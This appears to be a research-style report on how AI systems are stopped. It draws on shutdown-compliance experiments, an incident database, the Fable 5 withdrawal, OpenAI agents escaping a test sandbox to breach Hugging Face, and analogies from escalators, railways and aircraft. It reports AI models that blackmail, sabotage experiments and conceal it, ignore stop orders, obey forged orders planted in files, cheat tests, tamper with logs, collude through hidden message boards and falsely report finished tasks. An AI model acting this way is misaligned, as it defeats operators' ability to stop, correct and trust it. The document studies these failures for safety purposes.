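Training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations similar to the test brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but it still misbehaved in very different situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models did. This fits Thornley's worry that a model penalised for one kind of interference may learn to avoid only that kind. Anthropic says its tests cannot yet rule out scenarios in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

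### Models that suspect a test

A perfect score also means less if the model recognised the test. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the first model in Anthropic's run of perfect scores. Anthropic chose not to publish its full results from the blackmail test and two similar ones, according to the model's system card (the company's report on its tests), as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. The model often wrote that it suspected an evaluation, so the company did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in a real emergency.

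Suspecting a test might make a model more or less obedient. A model that suspects a blackmail scenario is a test may behave well because it assumes someone is watching. In the maths test, Gemini's reasoning sometimes raised the possibility that the real puzzle was to finish the problems despite the shutdown message. Google DeepMind found such reasoning in 33% of non-compliant runs under the original instructions, and in 89% of the smaller number of non-compliant runs that remained after the model was warned about the shutdown. Without the same figures for compliant runs, it is unclear how much the suspicion contributed to non-compliance.

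Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, were able to make that comparison for a different kind of misconduct. In their simulated AI laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment in seven of the 12 runs in which it said it suspected a test, and in four of the eight in which it did not. The difference is too small to show that suspicion affected its behaviour.

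### Stop orders during coding work

Recordings of real work make a test harder to recognise. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, took recordings of coding agents, cut them off at various points, inserted a stop order, and asked a model to continue from there. They used 50 tasks from each of three collections:

- SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems;
- Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands;
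- SWE-chat, a set of recorded conversations between developers and coding agents.

In the main experiment, the model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check the order's digital signature to confirm that it came from the authorised operator. The researchers blocked further commands, so they measured the model's response, not an actual shutdown. Across 63,000 tests, the seven models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

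Earlier runs left out the signature check and the instructions that identified the trusted operator. The researchers also hid false stop orders in files and database results that the agents read as part of their work. An agent should ignore such an order, because anyone able to edit a file could have written it. The results for Terminal-Bench were:

| Model | Ignored or refused an order, with signature check | Ignored or refused an order, without check | Obeyed a false order in a file, without check |
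|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When models had no way to check an order, the ones that obeyed most readily were often the easiest to stop with a false one. If the wholesale firm's agent behaved like Gemini 3.1 Pro, a supplier might be able to halt it by writing an order to stop in an invoice. An agent like Fable 5 would probably ignore that order, but it might also ignore an unsigned order from the manager.

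With the check available, most of the models rarely failed to comply. The signature may not explain all of the improvement, because the same instructions also told the models whom to trust and how to respond. There were also fewer runs without the check, with 300 responses per model on each benchmark.

Models sometimes failed to comply with an order even after receiving confirmation that it was genuine. These cases made up 60.8% of the failures to comply on SWE-chat, or roughly 180 of 21,000 tests. Some of these failures may be less serious than they look. In 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses for which the researchers classified a reason, the model accepted the order but selected "postpone".

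#### The reasons models gave

A separate model sorted the stated reasons for not complying. On Terminal-Bench, 38.6% of the non-compliant responses called the order suspicious, and 22% prioritized the task. Most of the responses that called the order suspicious came from Qwen, which seldom used the signature check that could have shown whether the order was genuine. On SWE-bench, about half of the non-compliant responses gave no reason, and 14.4% mentioned that the work was nearly finished. Biyani and colleagues caution that a model's stated reason does not establish its actual motive.

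Some models respond to a shutdown order by rushing to finish their task. One test message told the agent that it had used 95% of its token budget, the amount of text it could process, and must terminate immediately. Kimi replied that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Without the signature check, this message had the highest rate of non-compliance, at 20.6% on SWE-bench and 31.1% on Terminal-Bench, while an order from a human overseer had the lowest, at 0.9% and 3.1%. An operator would therefore do better to send a plain order than one attached to a warning about resources.

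The timing of an order also affects compliance, but not in a consistent direction. On SWE-bench, failures to comply rose from 0.3% near the start of the recording to 1.2% near the end, partly because more models wrote that they were almost done. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's noncompliance rate fell from 21.6% to 2.9% as it questioned less often whether the order was genuine.

In 77% of the failures to comply in the runs without the check, the model kept working without refusing or asking for more time. An operator who watches only for explicit refusals would miss most of these failures, so monitoring software should check whether the activity has ended.

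#### What the coding tests leave out

Biyani and colleagues had two other models rate whether each transcript looked like a test, on a scale where 1 means certainly a test. The SWE-chat transcripts scored 0.79 on average, transcripts from real use scored 0.81, and the two benchmarks scored about 0.95 or higher. The SWE-chat transcripts therefore looked no more like tests to the judges than real use did, but this does not show whether the tested models recognised that they were being tested.

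The method measures only what a model does after an order arrives, so an agent that persuaded its manager never to send one would appear fully compliant. The models were also pursuing assigned tasks, so the tests provide little evidence about how a system with a harmful goal acquired in training would respond. Palisade's test and the Terminal-Bench test are too different to show that Grok 4.6 is more willing to be shut down than Grok 4. Grok 4 often resisted in Palisade's test, while Grok 4.6 failed to comply with only 0.4% of orders on Terminal-Bench when it could check them.

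### Giving models a way to object

A system may interfere less if it has an approved way to raise a problem. Gomez (2026) reports in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* that she tested this in 2025 on ten models in the blackmail scenario. Giving the models a channel for reporting their concerns reduced the share of runs with harmful actions from 38.73% to 1.21%.

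Her 2026 experiment was about cheating on coding tasks. Eight models worked on nine problems with faulty automatic tests that could reject a correct solution. A model could cheat by writing the expected answer into its code or changing the tests. Each arrangement below had 360 runs.

| What the models received | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither a reporting channel nor a written policy | 23.6% |
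| A channel for reporting problems to an independent authority | 15.0% |
| A written policy against cheating | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

With both measures, six of the eight models never cheated, and the share of problems they solved did not fall. The other two, both Gemini models, still cheated in some cases. One of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, cheated more often with the reporting channel alone than with neither measure. A reporting channel therefore seems to work best when a model is also told what it must not do.

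The 2025 result is more relevant to shutdown because the coding experiment involved no shutdown order. In the resist-or-comply inequality, a reporting channel may raise the value of complying by giving a model another way to achieve its goal. The 2025 result does not show whether a model would accept a payment or trust a promise of restart, or what the model would do if the people who received its report rejected it.

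Lynch and colleagues simulated a laboratory in which an agent had twice objected to an experiment that it believed would remove a model's ability to say that it withdrew its consent. People had rejected the objections, and the project leader had declared the decision final and restricted the agent's permission to post messages. The agent interfered with the experiment without authorisation in about 100 of 240 runs, with 20 runs for each of 12 models.

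Most models told the team what they had done. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, interfered openly in 13 of its 20 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, interfered in 19 and concealed it in 11. Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that would produce such behaviour and refined this one on particular models, so the rates do not predict how often models would interfere in ordinary use. They also did not run a version in which the project leader agreed to reconsider, so the tests do not show whether having no way to appeal contributed to the interference.

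In another of their simulations, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder send investors a misleading payment notice, then found evidence that he was concealing a payment to himself. He told the agent to stop taking actions, but while he was away, it warned the investors not to rely on the notice. That warning would count as a failure in a test of obedience to stop orders, although the investors had good reason to want it.

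## The record of incidents: what stopped AI systems in practice

Laboratory tests show how a model responds to a stop order, but in most publicly recorded incidents nothing interrupted the system. Perez examined 1,213 reports of harm involving AI systems and found no stop of any kind in 972 of them, or about 80%.

### How Perez coded the incidents

The reports come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that a nonprofit organisation maintains. It lists alleged harms and near misses that would not have happened without an AI system. Perez took the May 2026 version, which had 1,480 entries going back to 2003, and set aside 80 to develop his questions. Two language models from rival companies, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers. For each incident they had to decide:

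1. whether the AI system was central to the harm (187 incidents failed this test, and Perez dropped them);
2. what, if anything, stopped the system;
3. whether a stop was feasible and, if none existed, what was missing.

Perez settled their disagreements by a procedure he had fixed in advance, and decided the contested cases involving agentic systems or physical harm himself.

In the 241 incidents that involved a stop, an organisation usually made the decision. Companies and other private bodies halted 76 systems, as Microsoft did in 2016 when its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages. Government agencies stopped 58, courts 41, and platforms or cloud providers 34. A technical cut-off inside the system, which most people would call a "kill switch", stopped only 32.

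What counts as a stop is not always clear. Perez excludes withdrawals that came after the harm was complete. In 2016, a security robot ran into a small child in a Californian shopping mall, and he treats it as never stopped, although the mall took its robots off patrol within days. Yet he counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018 as a stop, even though it followed a pedestrian's death. He reports that deciding the contested cases the other way would raise the no-stop share to about 86%. Counting every prompt withdrawal as a stop would lower that share.

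### What was missing when nothing stopped the system

Perez found no incident in which a stop would have been impossible even in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have pressed a switch or invoked a legal power but did not. In the other 632, no stop was available. In 506 of these, a technical means existed, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to use it or to make someone else use it. In the remaining 126, there was no technical means.

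His example of missing authority is COMPAS, an algorithm that American courts used to estimate how likely defendants were to reoffend. Journalists and litigants documented its errors and racial skew, but the courts that heard the challenges did not halt it, and no other body had the job of reviewing or suspending it.

Among the incidents with no available stop, the missing element varied by type of harm. It was authority in 92% of those involving economic harm, 90% of those involving societal harm and 83% of those involving false or harmful information. For physical harm the figure was only 20%, because most of those cases lacked the technology to stop the system.

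Perez also classified the systems by autonomy. His "agentic" category includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots as well as software agents, while "assistive" systems help a person decide. His percentages and counts together give this breakdown:

| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic | 883 | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
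| Assistive | 210 | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |

Stops were more common at higher levels of autonomy, rising from 18% of incidents with non-agentic systems to 32% with agentic ones. The pattern remained when Perez controlled for the type of harm. He cannot tell whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous systems or because those systems are more dangerous.

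He concludes that there is usually no technical means of stopping agentic systems. That is true of the 35 agentic incidents in which no stop was available, 30 of which lacked the technology. But in 47 others, a stop was available and nobody used it, so failure to act was more common than missing technology. Of the 30 incidents that lacked the technology, 23 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so they provide very little evidence about systems like the wholesale firm's agent.

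Shutdown resistance barely appears in the data. Perez identifies two cases. In 2022 a driverless Cruise taxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers after its operators first tried to correct it. Neither description shows that the system was acting to avoid being switched off.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

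The database contains only incidents that someone reported. Stops that prevent harm seldom make the news, so the 80% figure does not measure how often people fail to stop dangerous systems in general. The database also over-represents visible harms such as deepfakes, and half the incidents date from 2024 or later.

The coding is another source of uncertainty. Claude and Codex agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, and in 60% on whether a stop was feasible. *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, runs from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). It was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second, although kappa tends to look low when most cases fall into one category. The models agreed less about a system's autonomy than about what had stopped it, so the finding on autonomy is among the weaker ones.

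Two models can agree on how to code an incident and both be wrong. Perez re-examined 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, chosen mostly because they were difficult or serious, and changed the coding of five.

The finding that missing authority predominates also depends on how Perez classifies harm from deepfakes and similar content on platforms. Perez's rules treat it as a legal gap, because victims mainly lack the protection of a legal duty and a remedy that works across borders. Perez also notes that platforms cannot reliably screen out such content in advance, and a reader who gives that fact more weight would classify many cases as technical instead. This choice has less effect on the results for physical harm, which include few of these cases.

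### The June 2026 directive

Perez's data end in May 2026, but the stops in the following two months are much better documented. The events leading to the first stop began on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use. Fable 5 added *classifiers*, programs that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

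Three days later, the Commerce Department intervened because someone had demonstrated a way around the safeguards. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department sent Anthropic an *is-informed letter*, a notice that particular exports now require a licence. The requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

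Anthropic complied with the order but disputed it. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statute to set out a transparent process. The government never published the order or disclosed a specific national-security finding, so outsiders could not judge whether its evidence was enough.

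The order was poorly matched to the danger because it restricted who could use the models, while the alleged defect was in the safeguards. If Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality, it would not have had to withdraw the models from everyone, and Americans could have kept using a model that the government considered unsafe. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide to the episode, advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls of this kind. Such controls would make a similar order less disruptive, but also less effective at stopping a dangerous model.

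Restarting took far longer than stopping. The government first allowed Anthropic to release the models to specific trusted partners, while Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick rescinded the controls on 30 June, after the company added safeguards. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after its withdrawal.

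Perez highlights this staged return, in which each step depended on evidence, because current rules on stopping AI systems include almost nothing about restarting them. However, the evidence was narrow, since blocking one known bypass does not establish that there are no others.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking a test of their hacking ability in what OpenAI intended to be an isolated environment. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure what they could do. The agents exploited flaws in a shared internal service, reached the internet, and used login details that other people had accidentally made public.

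Hugging Face noticed the intrusion without any warning from OpenAI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company uses language models to sort its security alerts, and that the connection between several alerts revealed the attack. Staff closed the flaws that had let the agents in, revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. They could do this without anyone's permission because the systems belonged to Hugging Face.

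They also did not need to know who the attacker was. On 16 July, Hugging Face could say that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model it used or who ran it. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the company's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The intruders moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face afterwards changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

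Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights, on its own computers. It says this let it finish in hours an analysis that would normally take days.

Hugging Face could end the agents' access to its systems but could not stop the agents, which continued to run at OpenAI. On 19 July they gained further control over OpenAI's research network, and the resulting alerts led OpenAI to investigate. The next day, OpenAI staff asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials they had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because an attacker had used them. This was how OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible, according to *Now we have a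 timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). Three days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach affected its data.

### The earlier chances to stop the agents

OpenAI had the means and the authority to stop its agents throughout. The technical report that OpenAI published in August shows how its response changed:

| Date in 2026 | What staff found | What they did |
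|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents scanning the internal network and using a shared service to exchange messages | Let the test continue |
| 5 July | Agents with administrator-level control of that service | Took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | No new finding; staff had applied fixes over the previous two days | Resumed the tests |
| 20 July | Evidence linking the agents to the Hugging Face breach | Blocked the test entirely and cut network access |

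On 27 June, staff had enough information to connect the suspicious activity to a particular test, but the on-call responders advised that stopping it was unnecessary. In Perez's terms, a stop was available and nobody used it. Ending that test would probably not have prevented the intrusion by itself, because agents in later tests carried it out. But it might have led staff to examine the agents' communications before those tests began.

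Under the 30-minute rule that OpenAI adopted afterwards, the responders would probably have had to pause the agents, since the alarm was not false.

The stop on 5 July removed a tool the agents were using. OpenAI also reported the flaw they had used to the software's developer and fixed it, but did not examine the agents' behaviour or ask whether they would look for another route. It acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the messages between agents. One day after the tests resumed, agents found another way to communicate through the same kind of service and reached the internet again. OpenAI had trained some of these agents during the weeks when earlier agents were exchanging messages and getting online.

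Some of the damage also outlasted the agents that caused it. On 19 July, agents from a different model, in a separate test, found security keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control. Stopping such a run therefore requires searching for what its agents have left behind. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts and six running programs that the agents had created, and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages.

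Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these earlier events as warnings that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes both the decision of 27 June and the shutdown that followed the intrusion, so the evidence for those comes mainly from OpenAI itself.

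Within that week, the investigators found about 1,200 agents communicating through the unauthorised message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents developed a general method of cheating on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept it, and some tried to tamper with logs. The investigators concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the scorer worked. The incident is therefore stronger evidence of agents breaking out of a restricted environment to finish a task than of agents trying to avoid shutdown. The attempted tampering matters whatever its purpose, because an operator may need those logs to decide whether to order a stop.

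Perez notes that neither the June directive nor Hugging Face's defence relied on a law written for stopping AI systems, though Congress received a bill for an AI Kill Switch Act in July.

### OpenAI's shutdown of its own research model

After OpenAI linked its agents to the breach, it had to shut down the model most responsible, an experimental model trained to be highly persistent and never meant for release. This should have been the easiest kind of shutdown, because OpenAI owned the model, controlled the computers it ran on and wanted to stop it, and few of its staff used it.

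The shutdown still took more than a week. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload involving that family of models had been shut down, and OpenAI had locked the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version, which had been handling little traffic. A willing developer can therefore believe it has stopped a model while a copy is still running. Feldgoise and colleagues' question about how anyone will verify a stop applies even when the developer checks its own machines.

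OpenAI kept the model rather than deleting it. It moved the saved versions to restricted storage, removed the copies it could find from their original locations, and began changing the keys that protected them. This preserved evidence for the investigation and the option of restarting the model, but it also meant that OpenAI had to guard the saved versions.

The conditions for resuming were stricter than on 7 July, when OpenAI resumed testing after fixing the known flaws. This time it judged whether each activity could resume safely. OpenAI said in late August that staff had to approve each use separately, with limited network access, monitoring and review. The hacking test remained disabled, and even less risky cyber tests did not restart automatically.

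This halt covered one family of models at one company. Wider proposals for slowing AI development followed. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to control its pace. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies and coordinating checks as models become more capable. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day. Perez points out that proposals about the pace of development do not settle who may stop a system that is already running, or how. OpenAI's experience in July suggests that confirming a company had paused would also require an accurate list of what it was running.

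### A stop order from an impostor

All of these stops came late or affected more people than intended. An agent can also stop too readily, as in the case Perez cites, in which a stranger used a copied display name. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise that case came from. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make six AI agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts and could run commands on their own virtual machines, and people instructed them through Discord, a chat service.

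A researcher changed their display name to that of the owner of Ash, one of the agents. Ash refused the researcher's requests in the channel where they had already been talking, because it noticed that the account's permanent identification number had not changed. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier attempt and accepted the name as proof of identity. On the researcher's orders, Ash deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and character, and handed over administrative access.

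The account is less clear about the shutdown. The case summary says Ash complied with a shutdown order, but a screenshot caption says only that it began preparing to shut down. Either way, the deletion was more serious because it was harder to reverse.

Storing the owner's permanent ID number in the agent's instructions would have helped on Discord, but Shapira and colleagues note that this would not carry over easily to an agent that also takes orders by email or through other services. A signature that the agent can verify anywhere, like the one in the coding tests, is a more general solution.

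Ash's case also showed that an agent may be unable to stop even when it agrees to. Another researcher, angry that Ash had published names without consent, pressed it to make larger and larger amends, and finally to leave the server. Ash agreed and announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but it replied again whenever someone new addressed it, because it could not block messages or halt its own processing. After more than an hour, its owner told it to stay, and it complied at once. In several other cases, agents reported completing tasks when the state of the computer showed otherwise, which is another reason to check that an agent's activity has ended.

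Agents can also pass illegitimate stop orders to one another. A third researcher persuaded Ash to save a link to a shared document of rules, which the researcher could still edit. The researcher later added an "Agents' Security Test Day", on which Ash was supposed to manipulate other agents into shutting down. When someone reminded Ash to check the date, it tried to make the other agents shut down. Checking signatures on orders from people would not be enough if agents still accepted unsigned orders from each other. Each agent would have to verify a stop order itself, even one from another agent with the same owner.

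## Comparison with escalators, chemical plants, railways and aircraft

Engineers and lawmakers have worked on ways to stop dangerous machines since the nineteenth century. Perez uses this history to show that stops are harder to arrange when the hazard is less visible or when stopping is itself dangerous. The arrangements differ mainly in who may order a stop, what signal prompts it, and what counts as a safe state.

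| Machine | Who may stop it | Usual signal | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | Anyone present | An accident in plain view | Steps at rest |
| Chemical plant | Trained operators, or an automatic safety system | An instrument reading past a set limit | A condition defined in advance for each process |
| Train | The driver, whom passengers can alert | A trackside signal, a radio call or an alarm | Brakes secured and following trains held back |
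| Aircraft | The crew in flight; a regulator for a whole fleet | Cockpit warnings; evidence from accidents | On the ground |

### The escalator button

Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey lost his footing near the bottom of an escalator in Somerville, Massachusetts. The Nightly's *Escalator accident* reports that his coat caught in the machinery when he fell, and that he struggled to unzip it and pull free. His clothing tightened around his throat. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that about twelve people walked past before one called the emergency services, roughly 18 minutes later. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

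The station had a marked stop button that anyone could use, and the emergency was visible to everyone who passed. Even the two people who tried to help pulled at the man briefly and moved on without pressing it. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders that they could press the button. In July, the same escalator caught another rider's clothing, and the person ahead pressed the button, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026). The rider escaped with a hand injury. The campaign may have helped, but one incident is not enough evidence to tell.

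A stop may also come sooner when someone on the spot is responsible for it. In Washington, a station manager stopped the escalators about 57 seconds after a person with a pushcart fell, according to *Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026), a report by the metro's safety regulator, WMSC.

A sudden stop can injure riders, so operators have a reason not to advertise the button. Perez recounts that Washington's transit authority once kept quiet about its buttons because it feared pranksters, and put up prominent signs only after a rider was strangled. Factories face the same trade-off. The European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices (MD Annex I 1.2.4.3)* (2015) accepts a protective collar around an emergency button to prevent accidental presses, provided people can still reach the button quickly.

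### Three categories of stop

For machinery, the international standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three kinds of stop, which the equipment maker Schneider Electric summarises. They differ in what happens to the power supply of the *actuators*, the motors and other parts that produce movement:

- *Category 0*: the control cuts the power immediately.
- *Category 1*: the machine uses its power to come to a controlled stop, and the control then cuts the power.
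- *Category 2*: the machine comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power.

According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint of a robot arm brakes as fast as it can in a category 0 stop, so the arm may swing off its programmed path, while a category 1 stop keeps it on the path. The company still uses category 0 when the arm exceeds a safety limit or a safety-related part of the control system fails, since a controlled stop needs a working controller. Category 2 is unsuitable for emergencies and, according to wenglor's *Stop Category*, is used only for changes of operating mode.

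Category 1 resembles a cooperative stop followed by a unilateral one. The wholesale firm could give its agent 30 seconds to finish its current email and list its open tasks, then revoke its credentials whether or not it had finished. If the agent sends one email a second and ignores the order, it will send 30 more wrong prices in that time. If the firm already distrusts the agent, it would do better to revoke the credentials at once, as in category 0.

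Cutting the power does not always make a machine safe. OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, warns that springs, capacitors and pressurised cylinders can store hazardous energy, and that a robot arm may drop on a worker if its hydraulic system loses pressure. The European Union's Machinery Regulation does not require an emergency stop on machines where one would not reduce the risk.

### Shutting down a chemical plant

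A chemical plant may hold material at high temperature and pressure in the middle of a reaction. If operators shut everything off at once, they might stop the cooling while the reaction is still producing heat, and cause the release they are trying to prevent. They therefore follow a written sequence that brings the plant to a defined safe state.

Chemical plants have several layers of protection. Operators respond to alarms first. If a reading still crosses a set limit, a *safety instrumented system* shuts the plant down automatically, using sensors, logic and valves that engineers normally keep separate from the main controller. If that fails, relief valves and physical containment limit the damage. In a common design, the shutdown valves need power to stay in their running position, so a power failure or broken wire also triggers the shutdown. AI chips that stop working unless their licence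 is renewed use the same principle.

Detection can fail even when the equipment works. In 2014, alarms at a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas, warned of high pressure. Operators blamed a familiar problem with condensate, which they believed was mostly water. The actual cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical. Its release killed four workers.

Attackers can also target the safety system. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. Separating the safety system from the main controller is therefore not enough if an intruder can reach both.

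The person who first notices a danger may not be qualified to shut down the plant. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge order one. The wholesale firm could adopt a similar rule, letting a supplier who spots a wrong price alert someone with authority over the agent.

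### Stopping one train on a network

Railway signals normally allow only one train at a time into each section of track, but a train that stops unexpectedly can still endanger the one behind it. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book told the guard of a stopped train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, placing small explosive charges on the rail as he went. A following train would set them off, and its driver had to stop. If the driver then received no further signal, he had to treat its absence as a danger signal.

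The guard needed 15 minutes to walk that distance at 3 miles an hour. Faster trains needed more room to stop, which made the walk longer. Railways replaced the charges with radio and telephone calls, and with a clip that a crew member attaches across the rails. The clip makes the signalling system detect the section as occupied and set the signals to danger without anyone having to decide.

Passengers also have an alarm, but on modern British trains it does not always apply the brakes. If the train is at a platform, it stays there. Between stations, the alarm alerts the driver, who can continue to the next platform, where passengers can get off safely. Letting the driver decide where to stop also limits the effects of misuse. One British operator recorded 219 malicious activations in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, an average of about 19 minutes each.

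This separation can be dangerous if passengers do not know whether anyone has received their alarm. In 2013, smoke filled a London Underground carriage at Holland Park station. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw little or no response and could not open the doors, so about thirteen climbed out onto the track. At Clapham Common in 2023, about 100 passengers left a train without waiting for staff. An AI operator should confirm that it has received a stop request, because otherwise the person who made the request may do something more drastic.

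#### A train that rolled away after it had stopped

Stopping a train safely also means keeping it stopped. On 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes supplied by a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and derailed, killing 47 people.

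The firefighters' shutdown removed what was keeping the train in place. Shutting down an AI agent could similarly end a safeguard it was enforcing, such as a block on payments to a fraudulent supplier. An operator needs to know what depends on a system before switching it off.

### Aircraft and the 737 MAX

An aircraft cannot stop safely in mid-air, so its crew must keep control until it lands. Pilots are supposed to abandon an unstable landing approach and circle for another attempt, but Perez cites a 2017 study that found they do so only about 3% of the time. Giving operators the means and a duty to stop evidently does not ensure that they will. The industry has responded with automated warnings that are difficult to ignore.

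Some aircraft have *envelope protection*, an automatic system that can override the pilot to keep the aircraft within safe limits, for example by preventing it from flying too slowly. This can save the aircraft from a pilot's mistake, but it also makes safety depend on the system responding correctly.

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automated system, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the nose down by adjusting the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. False sensor readings triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in 2019, while the pilots tried to raise the nose. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

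The pilots had switches that could cut power to the motor MCAS used. The Lion Air crew did not use them. The Ethiopian crew did, but they could not adjust the stabiliser by hand at high speed and apparently restored the power, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again. Cutting the power stopped MCAS but also disabled the motor the pilots needed to undo its effects. The wholesale firm would face a similar problem if it revoked the agent's administrator account and then found that no other account could close the servers the agent had rented.

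#### Grounding the fleet

China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash. European regulators followed on 12 March and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on 13 March. None of them waited for investigators to establish the cause. The FAA let aircraft already in flight continue to their next planned landing, so the order did not create a new danger.

The FAA lifted its ban 20 months later, after Boeing had changed the software and regulators had reviewed it and required new training. Each aircraft still needed the specified corrections before it could fly again. When the FAA grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 after two battery incidents, it likewise required operators to modify the battery system before further flight. Both orders made the fleet's return depend on evidence that the airlines had removed the danger, not on a set date or the end of the accident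 investigation.

### What carries over to AI systems

A stop needs to be independent of what it stops. OSHA describes a *limiting device* that restricts how far a robot can move, whatever its control program commands. A bank could similarly limit an agent by refusing payments above a set amount. The Saudi malware shows that the agent must also be unable to change that limit.

An agent also needs a planned shutdown sequence, which its operator should rehearse. For example, software outside the agent could block new tasks, cancel scheduled messages, record unfinished payments and close rented servers before revoking the agent's last credentials. A rehearsal might reveal that the servers can only be closed from the agent's own account. If the agent is causing harm, though, the operator may have to cut its access first and clean up afterwards.

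Limits on speed can make a slow stop adequate. Perez points out that no rule can shorten a train's braking distance, but a speed limit can ensure that the train has room to stop. If the manager takes ten minutes to notice a wrong price and stop the agent, an agent that sends 20 emails a minute will have sent 200. A limit of two a minute would reduce that to 20.

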